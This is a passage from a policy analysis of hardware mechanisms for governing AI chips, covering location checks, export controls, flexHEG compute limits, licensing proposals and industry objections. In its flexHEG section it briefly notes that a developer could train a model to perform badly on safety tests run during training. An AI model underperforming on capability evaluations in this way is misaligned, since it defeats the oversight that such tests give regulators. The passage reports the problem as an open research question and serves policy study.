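In September 2026 Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, published *Tracking AI Chips*, which assessed whether several methods of locating exported chips were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed signals between chips and trusted servers met all four criteria. Several other methods, including video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software and satellite positioning, fell short on security.

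This result is a problem for the attestation route in the House text of the Chip Security Act. An owner's statement would probably rely on the owner's own inventory system, a method CSET does not consider secure enough. CSET recommends that BIS initially accept any method that meets all four criteria, so CSET agrees with the bill's flexible approach but would set a stricter standard.

The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips each method would detect and at what cost. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. This is strong evidence about which method is cheaper, at least within the conditions the team modelled, but it does not show how much smuggling the checks would prevent. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added cost to smugglers could deter some of them, but that the exact effect is unknowable. He also said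 that timed signals have serious limitations, and recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads.

Signals from exported chips make inspections more productive. Suppose 100,000 chips have gone abroad and smugglers have diverted 5,000 of them. If inspectors have time to look for only 1,000 chips and pick them at random, they would find about 50 missing. Now suppose 94,000 chips respond from the right region, and the 6,000 that don't are the 5,000 diverted chips and 1,000 that are faulty or offline. If the inspectors pick their 1,000 from those 6,000, they would find about 830 missing. BIS gets a much shorter list of chips to investigate, which is the benefit Fist described to Reuters.

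The example assumes that a diverted chip cannot fake its location. In the proposal *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga, another researcher at the Institute for Progress, concedes that a smuggler can easily take a chip offline but argues that the loss of contact would raise the alarm. Burga expects faking locations at scale to be very difficult. *The Chip Security Act*, a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, also supports the bill and accepts that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It regards the checks as a cheap deterrent in the meantime, particularly for large data centres, where a smuggler would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips.

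### Mechanisms in exchange for market access

Supporters also argue that location checks would let American companies sell more chips abroad. If BIS cannot tell which buyers in a country are smuggling, it has to restrict sales to the whole country or accept that some chips will be smuggled. Broad restrictions push honest buyers towards Chinese suppliers. CAIS Action Fund believes that verification would let BIS allow sales to trusted partners and still catch diversion.

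Conditional export controls would restrict a chip less if it has approved security features. Burga's proposal would have changed a licence exception for small orders, which let a company in one of dozens of partly restricted countries receive chips equivalent to up to 1,700 H100s a year without an export licence. Burga wanted to cut the limit to 200 in countries with a high risk of diversion, including Malaysia, but keep it at 1,700 for chips that BIS had certified as highly secure. To be certified, a chip would need location verification or a way to throttle itself when misused, and its protections would have to be costly to remove.

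Suppose a Malaysian company wanted 1,000 H100s in one year. At Burga's implied price of $25,000 each, the order would be worth $25 million. Without the certificate, Nvidia could sell the company only 200 chips, for $5 million, unless it obtained an export licence. With the certificate, it could fill the whole order. The extra $20 million in sales would give Nvidia an incentive to build or switch on the mechanism without a government order.

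The same rule would make smuggling harder, though perhaps not by much. Ten shell companies could have collected 17,000 untracked chips a year under the old limit. Under Burga's limit they could collect 2,000, and a smuggler would need 85 shells to reach 17,000. According to Burga, a shell can cost as little as a few thousand dollars, so 75 more might cost a few hundred thousand, while the chips would cost $425 million. The added expense would not stop a well-funded smuggler, but the larger number of buyers might, since each one leaves more paperwork and gives investigators another chance to notice something odd.

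Burga's version would tighten controls on ordinary chips rather than loosen them on secure ones, so export restrictions would be no weaker than before if a mechanism failed. Other versions could open markets that are now closed. Burga would not extend either approach to China or Russia, whose governments have the means and the motive to defeat the mechanisms. He also opposes a blanket mandate for mechanisms that still need years of research, though he considers one reasonable for location checks that use functions already in the chip.

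The November BIS rule has made the details of this plan out of date. According to Holland & Knight's lawyers, it abolished both the licence exception that Burga wanted to amend and the special authorisation for approved data centres. Burga had cited part of that authorisation as the clearest existing case of a conditional control, because applicants had to be able to verify that their chips had stayed in the approved country. The Malaysian company in the example would now need a licence for any quantity of chips. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS will judge such applications case by case and consider how effective the country's own export controls are and how well the country works with BIS. BIS could also consider location checks, which would preserve Burga's incentive in a new form.

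Conditional licensing fits exports much better than domestic sales. The US government can offer a Malaysian buyer more chips in return for accepting a hardware mechanism because it already restricts that buyer's purchases. A developer in Texas can buy as many chips as it can afford, so the government has no restriction to lift and would have to mandate the mechanism or offer another incentive.

### Chips bought inside the United States

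An export-only rule is weakest against smugglers who buy their chips in America. Suppose a front company in Texas orders 500 chips to a local warehouse, then ships them to Hong Kong labelled as ordinary computer parts. The Chip Security Act would apply only once the chips left the country, and compliance would then depend on a smuggler who was already breaking the law. Nobody would be expecting a signal from these chips, so their silence would go unnoticed, unlike that of a tracked chip in Malaysia.

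It is uncertain how often diversion begins with a purchase in the United States. Few schemes are known, and a count of prosecutions would probably overstate the domestic share, because American agents are more likely to uncover a scheme that passes through a warehouse in Texas than one that runs from a factory in Taiwan to a distributor in Malaysia. Kondi's research is biased toward understating it, because it drew on Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data, which would rarely show a purchase in Texas.

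Whether an export-only rule covers a smuggled chip may depend more on how the chip leaves the country than on where the smuggler bought it. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million of GPU servers to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, El Español reports. If the accusation is true, the papers declared an export, and the Chip Security Act would have required a way to detect the servers' diversion even if he had bought them in Texas. The gap in an export-only rule is widest for chips that leave without an honest description of what they are.

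Supporters reply that most smugglers re-export chips from other countries instead of buying them in the United States. If that is right, as Erich Grunewald believes, an export rule would cover the main smuggling route. Import figures are consistent with his account. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand ranked third, fourth and fifth in the world for AI chip imports relative to the size of their economies. Smugglers who buy in the United States also risk being caught by American police and customs officers. The Foundation for American Innovation wants to increase that risk through the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a separate bill that would reward whistleblowers who report chip smuggling.

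These are good reasons to start with exports, but they are based on smuggling patterns from before any tracking requirement. Once tracking can reveal that chips in Malaysia have been diverted, untracked chips from Texas will be worth more to smugglers, and more chips could be smuggled from within the United States. Renting could shift too. ChinaTalk warns that the November BIS rule might simply move China's rented computing from Johor, Malaysia, to the suburbs of Washington.

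IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests combining location checks with a central registry of chips. If the registry included domestic sales, investigators could ask the Texan front company where its 500 chips had gone. Frontier developers would also have to account for their chips, but the registry would record only who held each chip and where, not which models developers trained on them.

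## The case for binding frontier developers at home

Neither the Chip Security Act nor a chip registry would reveal what developers train. Supporters of including domestic developers think the most dangerous AI systems will come from a few leading companies that mostly hold their chips legally, so they want mechanisms that can check or limit training in those companies' own clusters.

Few proposals for hardware-enabled governance call outright for a domestic mandate. The most detailed design is flexHEG, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned James Petrie, Onni Aarne and others to study. Their 2025 paper, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, focuses mainly on agreements between states. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes tools that governments and developers could choose to use later.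 The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an AI think tank, goes furthest and asks the US government to require licences for the chips used for frontier models.

### Few developers and no outside check

The argument for binding frontier developers at home starts with how few there are. O'Gara and colleagues count only a handful, each of which spends hundreds of millions of dollars or more and typically trains on over 100,000 H100s. A rule for clusters of that size would exempt startups and university laboratories. It would also exempt almost all other chip users, since high-end AI chips were fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2023. By CAIS Action Fund's figures, most of the world's AI supercomputing capacity is in the United States, where an export-only rule would not apply.

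Outsiders also have no reliable way to check these companies' promises. Researchers can study the inner workings of a finished model, but their techniques cannot yet give another party reliable proof, according to *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board. The brief calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify instead.

A developer can easily falsify its own reports of how it uses its chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that reports using 20% of its data centre for training and the rest to serve customers, when the whole site is working on one training run. A cloud provider that rented out the chips might notice this from the traffic between them, but a developer that owns its data centre has no such provider. The Future of Life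 Institute (2024) tried to address this weakness when BIS proposed making AI developers report on their work. It asked for a registry of large chip clusters and, later, for checks on the chips' location and use, so that BIS could compare the developers' reports with a second source.

Competition makes unverified promises harder to keep. O'Gara and colleagues expect commercial pressure to push some companies into releasing models before properly assessing the risks. A developer that suspects its rivals are ignoring a safety rule has a reason to do the same, even if every company would prefer that all of them comply. Reliable evidence that the others are complying would remove that reason.

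The last premise is that chips can supply this evidence without exposing trade secrets. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed an early scheme that, like proof of learning, relies on snapshots of training. As Petrie and Aarne describe it, the system copies a chip's memory at random moments and stores a hash of each copy in secure hardware. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the copy. An auditor can later demand the full copies, with the code and data behind them. A doctored copy's hash would not match the stored one.

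The auditor would need to examine only a random sample of chips. If a developer used 2% of its chips for a hidden run, a random sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The developer would then have to explain a piece of a model it had never declared.

The scheme's drawback is that the auditor sees the model and the data. Skilled engineers could also need a long time to check that nobody had disguised a forbidden run as a permitted one. Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers could keep the logs on site unless there is an incident, as with aircraft flight recorders, or release them after a delay, when the secrets in them are less valuable. FlexHEG is meant to avoid this disclosure by running the audit inside the machine.

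### A training run under flexHEG

Suppose a federal law stops any training run at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations unless a regulator has approved more. A 2023 executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report models trained with more than that number of operations. The Texan developer has 100,000 chips as fast as H100s, each capable of about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If training achieves 40% of that speed, the cluster performs about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reaches the limit in 29 days.

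Each chip sits in a sealed enclosure with its memory and an auditing processor, which the designers call a guarantee processor. The processor's design is public, so the developer can check it for back doors. In the version that Petrie and Aarne consider more robust, all data and instructions reach the chip through a component that the auditing processor can read.

The auditing processor can look at the chip's memory, instructions, network traffic, operation counters and power use. Anyone trying to fool it would have to falsify all of these consistently. It can also repeat a random sample of the chip's calculations. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to redo the work of one of the 192 processing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip. A record of every operation would be too large to keep on each device, because across 100,000 chips it would grow by about a gigabyte a second.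 For large clusters, the processors need a compact summary, such as a running count of operations.

The limit is part of the processor's firmware, and the processor accepts new firmware only if enough authorised parties have signed it. Congress might give signing keys to five bodies, including the Commerce Department and the developer, and require three signatures for any change. Neither the department nor the developer could then change the limit alone. But the design would also work with the developer as the only signatory, and the developer could then raise its own limit at any time.

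A developer might refuse to install a stricter rule. To prevent this, the chip would stop working unless it received a new operating licence periodically, perhaps every three months. Each licence would specify the oldest firmware version still allowed. The licence could arrive by any channel, so the cluster would not need an internet connection.

This gives the signatories a lot of power. The designers would limit that power with a fallback rule that nobody could revoke, such as a cap on cluster size. The fallback would protect a university with a few hundred chips, but not a frontier developer, whose business depends on a huge cluster. The fallback would also be a security risk, because the signatories couldn't fix a flaw in it without the users' cooperation.

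Counting the operations is complicated because chips pass work back and forth. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. The true total is 3,000. If each chip kept only a single running total, A would add the 3,000 reported by B to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate entry for every chip:

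1. Each chip restarts before the run, which clears its memory, and gets a new identity with a count of zero.
2. The auditing processor adds to that count as the chip works.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches its whole list of counts.
4. The receiving processor adds any chips missing from its own list. If a chip is on both lists, it keeps the higher count.

Chip A's list now shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the right total. In the Texan cluster, each of the 100,000 entries would be about 10²¹ after 29 days, and together they would reach the limit. The lists are small, at roughly 30 megabytes for a million chips. The method can miss some work, such as a chip's failed attempts at a problem, if the chip never sends them anywhere.

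A developer could also stop just below the limit, save the partly trained model and load it into a "new" run, whose operation count would start from zero. The auditing processors would therefore restrict data from outside the cluster. An auditor could inspect a dataset in advance and certify its hash. Uncertified data would have to wait, except for small amounts, which the processors would log. Petrie and Aarne estimate that with a three-month wait, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ operations by restarting. Without the wait, the Texan cluster could reach that total in under ten months.

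When the run ends, the regulator receives a signed certificate that the run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The certificate does not reveal the exact count, the code, the data or the model. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), promises that the hardware would never report to anyone without the owner's permission and review, so the law would have to require the developer to hand over the certificate. Even without the certificate, the chips would enforce the limit by halting when they reached it.

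FlexHEG processors could also require a developer to run safety tests during training, and could stop the run if the model became too capable. However, a developer could train the model to do badly on the tests, and Petrie and colleagues regard preventing this as a very difficult open problem. A limit on operations is easier to enforce because the chips can count them directly.

If someone cuts into the enclosure, a conducting mesh in its wall detects the break. A battery keeps the sensors running if someone cuts the power. When the mesh detects a break, the enclosure wipes the secret keys, so the chip can no longer sign certificates. That would be enough if the regulator only wanted evidence, but a chip without its auditor could still train models. To enforce a limit, the enclosure must also disable the chip permanently, for instance with a voltage surge.

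A domestic regulator might manage with less protection against tampering. If inspectors can visit the data centre, a seal that shows damage may be enough, because a company would struggle to open thousands of enclosures without anyone noticing. International agreements need stronger enclosures, since a government might help its own developers break in. Aarne and Petrie (2025) say in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that flexHEG's most distinctive advantages are in that international setting.

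### The Future of Life Institute's continuous licences

The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) proposes a simpler and blunter mechanism. BIS would license chips in clusters above a set computing threshold. The chips would need regular renewal signals from authorised servers, and would shut down if a signal failed to arrive or they detected that they were outside an approved area. Unlike flexHEG, this would not require the chip to have any information about the training run.

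The licences would apply to chips that power American frontier models dangerous enough to need export controls. A cluster in Texas that trained such a model would seem to need a licence, but the institute does not mention domestic clusters. Its stated reason for the licences, keeping the models from adversaries, supports them better abroad than at home, because a licence in Texas would not stop a foreign army from running a freely published model on unlicensed chips.

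Another of the institute's recommendations supports binding domestic developers more strongly. It would require every developer of large-scale models to build in an off-switch that automatically halts a system when it behaves dangerously, and only a human could turn the system back on. The institute doesn't say that the switch must be in the chip.

In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the institute describes operating licences that run out after a fixed amount of computing. If the amounts are small, the issuer can turn a model off by not renewing its licence. On the Texan cluster, a licence for 10²⁴ operations would run out in about seven hours. Aguirre would also require developers to report models above 10²⁵ operations, at first with good-faith estimates and later with cryptographic proof, and would cap the computing behind any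 model at 10²⁷ operations.

Aguirre accepts that progress in algorithms would weaken a fixed cap. He cites a study in which the computing that image-recognition systems needed to reach the same performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier models followed that trend, matching a model that took 10²⁷ operations would take about 1.6 × 10²⁶ two years later, and regulators would have to keep lowering the cap. They could do so quickly if the hardware could be updated with new rules, but they would still have to decide on the right number.

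### What developers already run on themselves

Some companies that a domestic rule would cover already use similar technology. Reuters reported in 2025 that Google tracks the location of its AI chips for security. Google also checks its chips remotely for tampering. Amazon uses its Nitro network cards to keep customers' virtual machines separate. Petrie and colleagues report that Amazon is also working on custom cards that would let it encrypt all traffic between its servers.

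Hardware attestation can help protect model weights from thieves or rogue employees who alter a server's software. The server signs a measurement of the software it has loaded, and the developer sends it the weights only if the measurement matches an approved version. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, have been extending this approach to produce signed records of how a model was trained. An outside auditor could also use these records.

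These systems suggest that developers can accept some monitoring of their chips, but they do not bind the developers, because each company decides what its checks are for. Google's tracking can reveal that a chip is missing, but it does not limit what Google trains on the rest. A developer that uses attestation writes its own list of approved software, so a run of 10²⁷ operations can pass as easily as one of 10²⁵. The company can also change the list, switch off the checks or keep the results to itself.

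A developer could bind itself voluntarily by loading a flexHEG rule that only outside signatories could change. Even a new chief executive could not then remove the limit alone. But the first company to do this would accept a restriction that its rivals had not. Voluntary use therefore does not solve the competition problem that O'Gara and colleagues describe, but a rule for all frontier developers might.

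### Old chips, custom chips and cost

A domestic mandate would have to deal with chips already in use that lack the new hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, April 2026) still listed older hardware and large-scale attestation among the practical difficulties of moving to systems like flexHEG. If a law covered only new chips, a developer could keep training on its old ones for years.

Petrie and Aarne would adapt existing clusters by replacing the network cards that carry data between servers. The new card could contain the auditing processor and read the chip's memory as well as the traffic. Amazon already puts its own network cards in some Nvidia systems, so the replacement is physically possible. But the card would be easier to bypass than a processor inside the chip. Large operators might also have to replace network and encryption systems they designed themselves, which Petrie and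 Aarne expect to be costly.

Some developers design their own AI chips, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A mandate that covered only Nvidia's products would give developers a reason to switch to other chips. A rule that applied to every sale of an AI chip could still miss a TPU that Google made for its own data centre. A domestic rule would work better if it applied to anyone operating a large cluster, whoever designed the chips.

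The replacement network card might work with several kinds of chip, because it can monitor a chip's data without relying on the details of the chip's design. TPUs would still be awkward to seal in large groups. They connect in a grid, so when one fails the others have trouble routing data around it, and opening the enclosure to repair it would weaken security.

Custom chips also make it harder for an independent party to hold the keys. When a developer trains on Nvidia chips, Nvidia is a separate company that can vouch for the hardware. When Google trains a model on TPUs in its own data centre, it has designed the chips, runs the cluster and owns the model. A signature from those chips would give a regulator little assurance unless an outside body had inspected the hardware and controlled how it received its keys.

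Nobody yet knows what flexHEG would cost at scale. Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers could bear roughly an extra 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it and 20% if there were high-level support. On a $10 billion cluster, 5% would be $500 million. These percentages are design targets, and the real cost could be higher.

The system could also slow the chips down. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting data on an H100's ordinary server connection would take the equivalent of about 0.5% of the chip's computing power, compared with about 3% for the fast links between chips and about 11% for traffic to the chip's memory. Designers could avoid encrypting memory traffic by putting the memory inside the enclosure with the chip. Dedicated circuits could also handle some of the encryption, as they already do in many network cards.

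### The timetable and the partial versions

In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build by 2030. By late 2026 the complete design did not exist, and meeting that goal looked very unlikely. They had estimated that a version for existing systems would take two to four years to deploy, provided it proved easy to integrate, so even a team that started in April 2025 would have finished between April 2027 and April 2029.

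Building the mechanism into the chips themselves would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers began in December 2026, frontier training would move fully to the new chips between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

One reason to expect faster progress has also disappeared. Petrie and colleagues hoped that export controls would create demand for secure hardware, and pointed to the AI Diffusion Rule, which set security requirements for some foreign data centres running controlled American models. BIS has since repealed that rule. Petrie and colleagues also expected demand from developers who wanted to protect their models from theft. Developers still want that protection, but this gives them no reason to let an outsider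 limit their training.

Because of these delays, the designers propose starting with weaker versions. The quickest would use software on the ordinary processors that manage the AI chips. A trusted execution environment would sign a record of the code and data in each training run, which an auditor could check by hand. The record would show what a developer had done with the monitored machines, but this version would not stop the developer from running different software. It would also require extending the GPUs' protected mode to training across many chips, the gap that Ansari noted.

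A firmware update could add some enforcement. The chips would need an operating licence, which the regulator would renew only after auditors had seen satisfactory records of recent training. If the Texan developer withheld its records, its chips would stop when the licence ran out. Aguirre says that current chips already contain the hardware needed for a first version of this kind of system. However, the chip designers would have to help, because many chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. An attacker with physical access might also defeat the signature check by disturbing the chip's voltage at the right moment.

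Seals and cameras would make that kind of attack harder to hide. Petrie and Aarne think a small team could adapt existing methods to AI data centres within one to three years. The system would be much more modest than flexHEG, since auditors would see more of the developer's work and the chips would be easier to tamper with. It could still expose a hidden training run or make a developer's licence depend on its records. That may be enough for a government that can already inspect the data centre and prosecute its owner.

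The same reasoning raises doubts about whether domestic regulation needs special chips. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a trusted intermediary, such as a cloud provider, could verify how domestic developers use their chips. This would be simplest for a developer that rents from an independent provider. The argument for a chip mechanism is stronger for developers such as Google, which own their data centres and would otherwise report on themselves.

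## Industry opposition and the case against any mandate

The Chip Security Act would not apply to clusters in the United States, so companies have had little reason to say whether they would accept hardware-enabled mechanisms there. Industry opposition is mostly about exports and comes mainly from chip designers and their trade associations. Cloud companies, frontier developers and firms that sell tracking services have different interests, and some stand to gain from rules that the chip designers oppose.

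### Who has opposed what

Chip designers sell worldwide, so they lose sales if foreign buyers stop trusting American chips. Their trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed the Chip Security Act in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), rejecting "blanket mandates" for new mechanisms on chips. However, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that criticised the bill in 2025, notes in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* that Nvidia, AMD and Intel had neither openly opposed nor endorsed it. Nvidia did publish a broad attack on kill switches that year, which did not distinguish between chips sold at home and abroad.

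A domestic mandate would directly affect cloud companies, because they run many of the largest American clusters. Transformer reports that in July 2025 TechNet, a technology trade group, joined the chip designers in asking the House to reconsider what they called "burdensome" tracking requirements for exports. Public positions from Amazon, Microsoft or Google on a mandate for their American data centres are hard to find, although Google already tracks its own chips for security.

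Frontier developers' positions on a domestic mandate are just as hard to find. Anthropic has publicly supported export controls to keep advanced chips from China, but this does not commit it to any mechanism in the chips it uses itself.

Firms that specialise in tracking sensitive shipments want the Chip Security Act to pass. Six of them wrote to congressional leaders in June 2026, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They argued that better verification would bring chip companies faster export approvals and access to new markets. A domestic mandate could give the tracking firms even more customers, but they promised only export benefits in the letter.

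### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in English and Chinese in August 2025. A week earlier, according to the Taipei Times, the Chinese government had summoned the company over a US proposal to put tracking functions in exported chips. CSIS says Chinese regulators cited claims that someone could remotely disable the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Nvidia therefore wanted to persuade Chinese customers that its chips had no hidden controls and American lawmakers not to require any.

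Nvidia's main argument is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure. Anyone who takes control of the switch can disable every chip that has one. Good security uses several layers of protection so that one failure does not bring down the whole system. When researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in computer processors, governments and companies hurried to fix them. Nvidia argues that a mandated backdoor would instead add a flaw on purpose.

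Nvidia also lists critical systems that use its processors, including MRI machines and air-traffic radar. These examples would matter more for a law requiring kill switches in all of Nvidia's products than for the Chip Security Act, which covers advanced data-centre chips and does not require a kill switch.

Nvidia supports diagnostic and monitoring software if the customer knows about it and consents. It rejects the comparison with phones that their owners can locate or wipe remotely, because those features are optional and the user controls them. Nvidia's statement doesn't mention location checks, and a check based on how long a signed reply takes to arrive needs neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. Transformer's explanation is that Nvidia sees tracking and backdoors as one commercial problem, since it could lose the trust of overseas customers over either.

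### The Clipper chip

Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones that the US government announced in 1993 and the National Security Agency had designed. Two phones with the chip could scramble a call so that outsiders could not listen. The government kept a way in, known as key escrow:

1. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of it.
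2. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, locked with the chip's own key.
3. Officials with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both halves, unlock the block and listen.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around the third step. The receiving chip checked whether the block was genuine using a checksum with only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until one passed, then make encrypted calls that the government could not unlock. Clipper was voluntary for the public, and few people bought it. According to CSIS, European and Asian firms used privacy to advertise rival products, while American companies lost business and reputation. The government had given up on the chip by 1996.

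Nvidia says that Clipper's flaws could have let malicious parties tamper with the software. The flaw that Blaze found instead let users escape the government's access. For AI chips, the closest parallel is a smuggler who fakes a location or a developer who fools an auditing processor. Either would make the mechanism useless without making the chip easier to hack.

Clipper is more relevant as a warning about mechanisms that depend on stored secrets. Anyone who stole both halves of the escrowed keys could have listened to private calls, and an operating licence would likewise make many chips depend on one issuer's keys. Location verification poses no equivalent risk, because knowing where a chip is doesn't give anyone access to the work on it. Clipper's commercial lesson is also uncertain, because buyers who disliked it could choose other encryption, whereas a company that needs a frontier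 cluster has few good substitutes for American chips.

### Dean Ball's argument against domestic monitoring

Dean Ball, a policy researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, addressed chips at home more directly. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that developers could opt into oversight by private bodies in return for protection from some lawsuits. Before that, he explained why he thought chip mechanisms were the wrong basis for a domestic system. His argument has five premises:

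1. Governments have used chips to limit or deny AI to adversaries, and it would be senseless to deny chips to the domestic economy.
2. A domestic mechanism would therefore have to do something else, such as examine a chip's computations for signs of malicious use.
3. That mechanism would be at least a government-mandated vulnerability in all frontier AI hardware, and at worst a way for the government to watch all the computing on it.
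4. Monitoring could push AI into an underground market, because people can already run sophisticated models on their own computers.
5. Most of what a domestic system should achieve is work that only the developer can do.

Ball's first premise is right about outright denial, but supporters of covering domestic developers want something narrower. The flexHEG rule described earlier would let the Texan developer use all its chips and would stop a training run only if it reached an approved limit. The rule would count operations without looking for malicious use, so Ball's second premise does not apply to every possible mechanism.

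To support the third premise, Ball cites a law that requires American telephone companies to make their networks accessible to police wiretaps. Chinese hackers who broke into those networks appear to have exploited this access. The case is strong evidence against any mechanism that gives officials live access to a developer's work, because a foreign government may find that access and use it too.

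FlexHEG's auditing processor is designed to issue only a certificate, to avoid the surveillance that Ball worries about. But the processor can read the chip's memory, and the parties who sign its firmware could replace a rule that counts operations with one that searches for particular code or data. Surveillance therefore remains possible, though it would require several signatories to cooperate or an attacker to steal several keys.

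The underground market is a serious problem for a rule about how people use finished models, because a laptop can run some of them. It is less of a problem for a rule about frontier training. Ball cites the training of "modestly sophisticated" models on scattered computers, but a company that needs 100,000 linked chips could not easily hide them.

Ball's fifth premise rests on his list of what frontier governance should encourage: research on controlling models, protection against users who try to defeat a model's safeguards, government testing before release, and public information about risks. A chip can't do any of this work, though it might confirm which data went into a training run or that a particular test took place, and it could help monitor use. But the list leaves out detecting or stopping undeclared training runs, which is what supporters of domestic scope most want from chips.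 Ball prefers rules for companies as a whole, partly because limits based on a model's characteristics go out of date. He points out that many such limits would have missed reasoning models, whose abilities owe much to additional training after the main run.

Ball also concedes some domestic uses. If chips could detect malicious use, companies that sell access to models would be under less pressure to monitor their customers. Developers who publish their models' weights would benefit most, because they cannot monitor how people use a downloaded model. Another idea, which he calls "eminently achievable", is for the government to relax federal permitting for large data centres that meet strict cybersecurity standards. That bargain would bind American developers through their data centres rather than their chips.

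### The same objections for exported chips

A security flaw in a chip is the same at home and abroad. Suppose every AI chip, domestic or exported, needs a new operating licence every 30 days, with renewal dates spread evenly, and an attacker knocks out the servers that issue the licences. The Texan developer would lose about 3,300 of its 100,000 chips a day, and a training run across all of them would be in trouble almost at once. The Malaysian cluster would lose the same share each day. If only exported chips needed licences, the attack would still stop the Malaysian cluster but not the Texan one.

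A mandate that covered domestic chips would make an attack on licences more damaging, because most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States. An export-only mandate would still expose American developers, who also rent clusters abroad. If Nvidia built one version of each chip for all its customers, chips used in the United States would contain the licence circuitry too. Whether a hacker could exploit it there would depend on how securely Nvidia had switched it off.

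The security objection is weaker for location checks, whether the chips are in Texas or Malaysia. A compromised server might reveal where a company keeps its chips or hide a diverted one, but the check has no command that stops a chip. CSIS warns that any feature that contacts an outside server gives attackers another target. The warning is fair for badly written software, and it would apply equally in both places.

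A separate objection, which hardly applies at home, is that a mandate could make foreign buyers distrust American chips. CSIS notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter jet, partly out of concern about US control through its software. Buyers of AI chips might likewise turn to suppliers elsewhere. Ball makes the related point that each new control gives adversaries more incentive to develop their own chips. But if the law applies to whoever operates a cluster, an American developer can't escape it by buying foreign chips for a cluster in Texas.

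Surveillance by the US government is a concern both abroad and at home, but the political objection is stronger at home, where the government would be monitoring its own citizens and companies. Someone could reasonably support location checks on exported chips and oppose workload monitoring in the United States. Supporting kill switches on exported chips but rejecting them at home purely on security grounds is harder to defend, because the switches would create the same weakness in both sets of chips.

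### The dispute over feasibility

In its March 2026 statement, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Foster said Nvidia's representatives told him privately, in technical discussions, that of course the company could comply, according to MIT Technology Review reporting relayed by Infobae. Foster said they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so the only source for the claim is Foster, who wants the bill to pass.

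Sources also disagree on what Nvidia has said about location verification. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and adds that prototypes already run on H100s. Infobae reports that Nvidia never publicly confirmed that the necessary technology existed.

Nvidia's later conduct is better evidence than either account. In November 2026 it began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to install Fleet Intelligence if they wanted official partner status, according to people cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it extended the requirement to neoclouds outside the United States. Nvidia is unlikely to make customers install software that it believes cannot work.

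This does not prove that the tool can catch a determined smuggler. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave neither a timetable nor the exact method it would use to verify locations during audits. The software runs on Hopper chips, including the H100, and on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but only the newer two have the cryptographic attestation that confirms a component is genuine. A dishonest operator might therefore deceive the tool more easily about an H100.

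CSIS collected the more specific technical objections. Some data centres have no internet connection, and large operators rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that fails to report has not necessarily been diverted. This is a good reason to follow up missing reports with inspections. CSIS also reports critics' claim that users could fool location checks with proxies or artificial delays. Proxies are a weakness of methods that rely on internet addresses. But added delay only makes a chip look farther away, so it can't make a chip in China appear to be in Kuala Lumpur.

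Cost is a weak objection. By CSIS's figures, the firmware and a year of running the servers would together cost less than 3% of the $500 million or more it takes to design a leading AI chip. Staff, audits and legal work would add to this. CSIS concludes that chipmakers worry more about the strategic risk than the technical cost.

The House text of June 2026 partly addresses the feasibility objection by accepting site audits and inventories, which need no new technology. It also replaced the six-month deadline that CSIS had criticised. An association that opposes any mandate can still object to the burden, but it would struggle to show that chip inventories are impossible.

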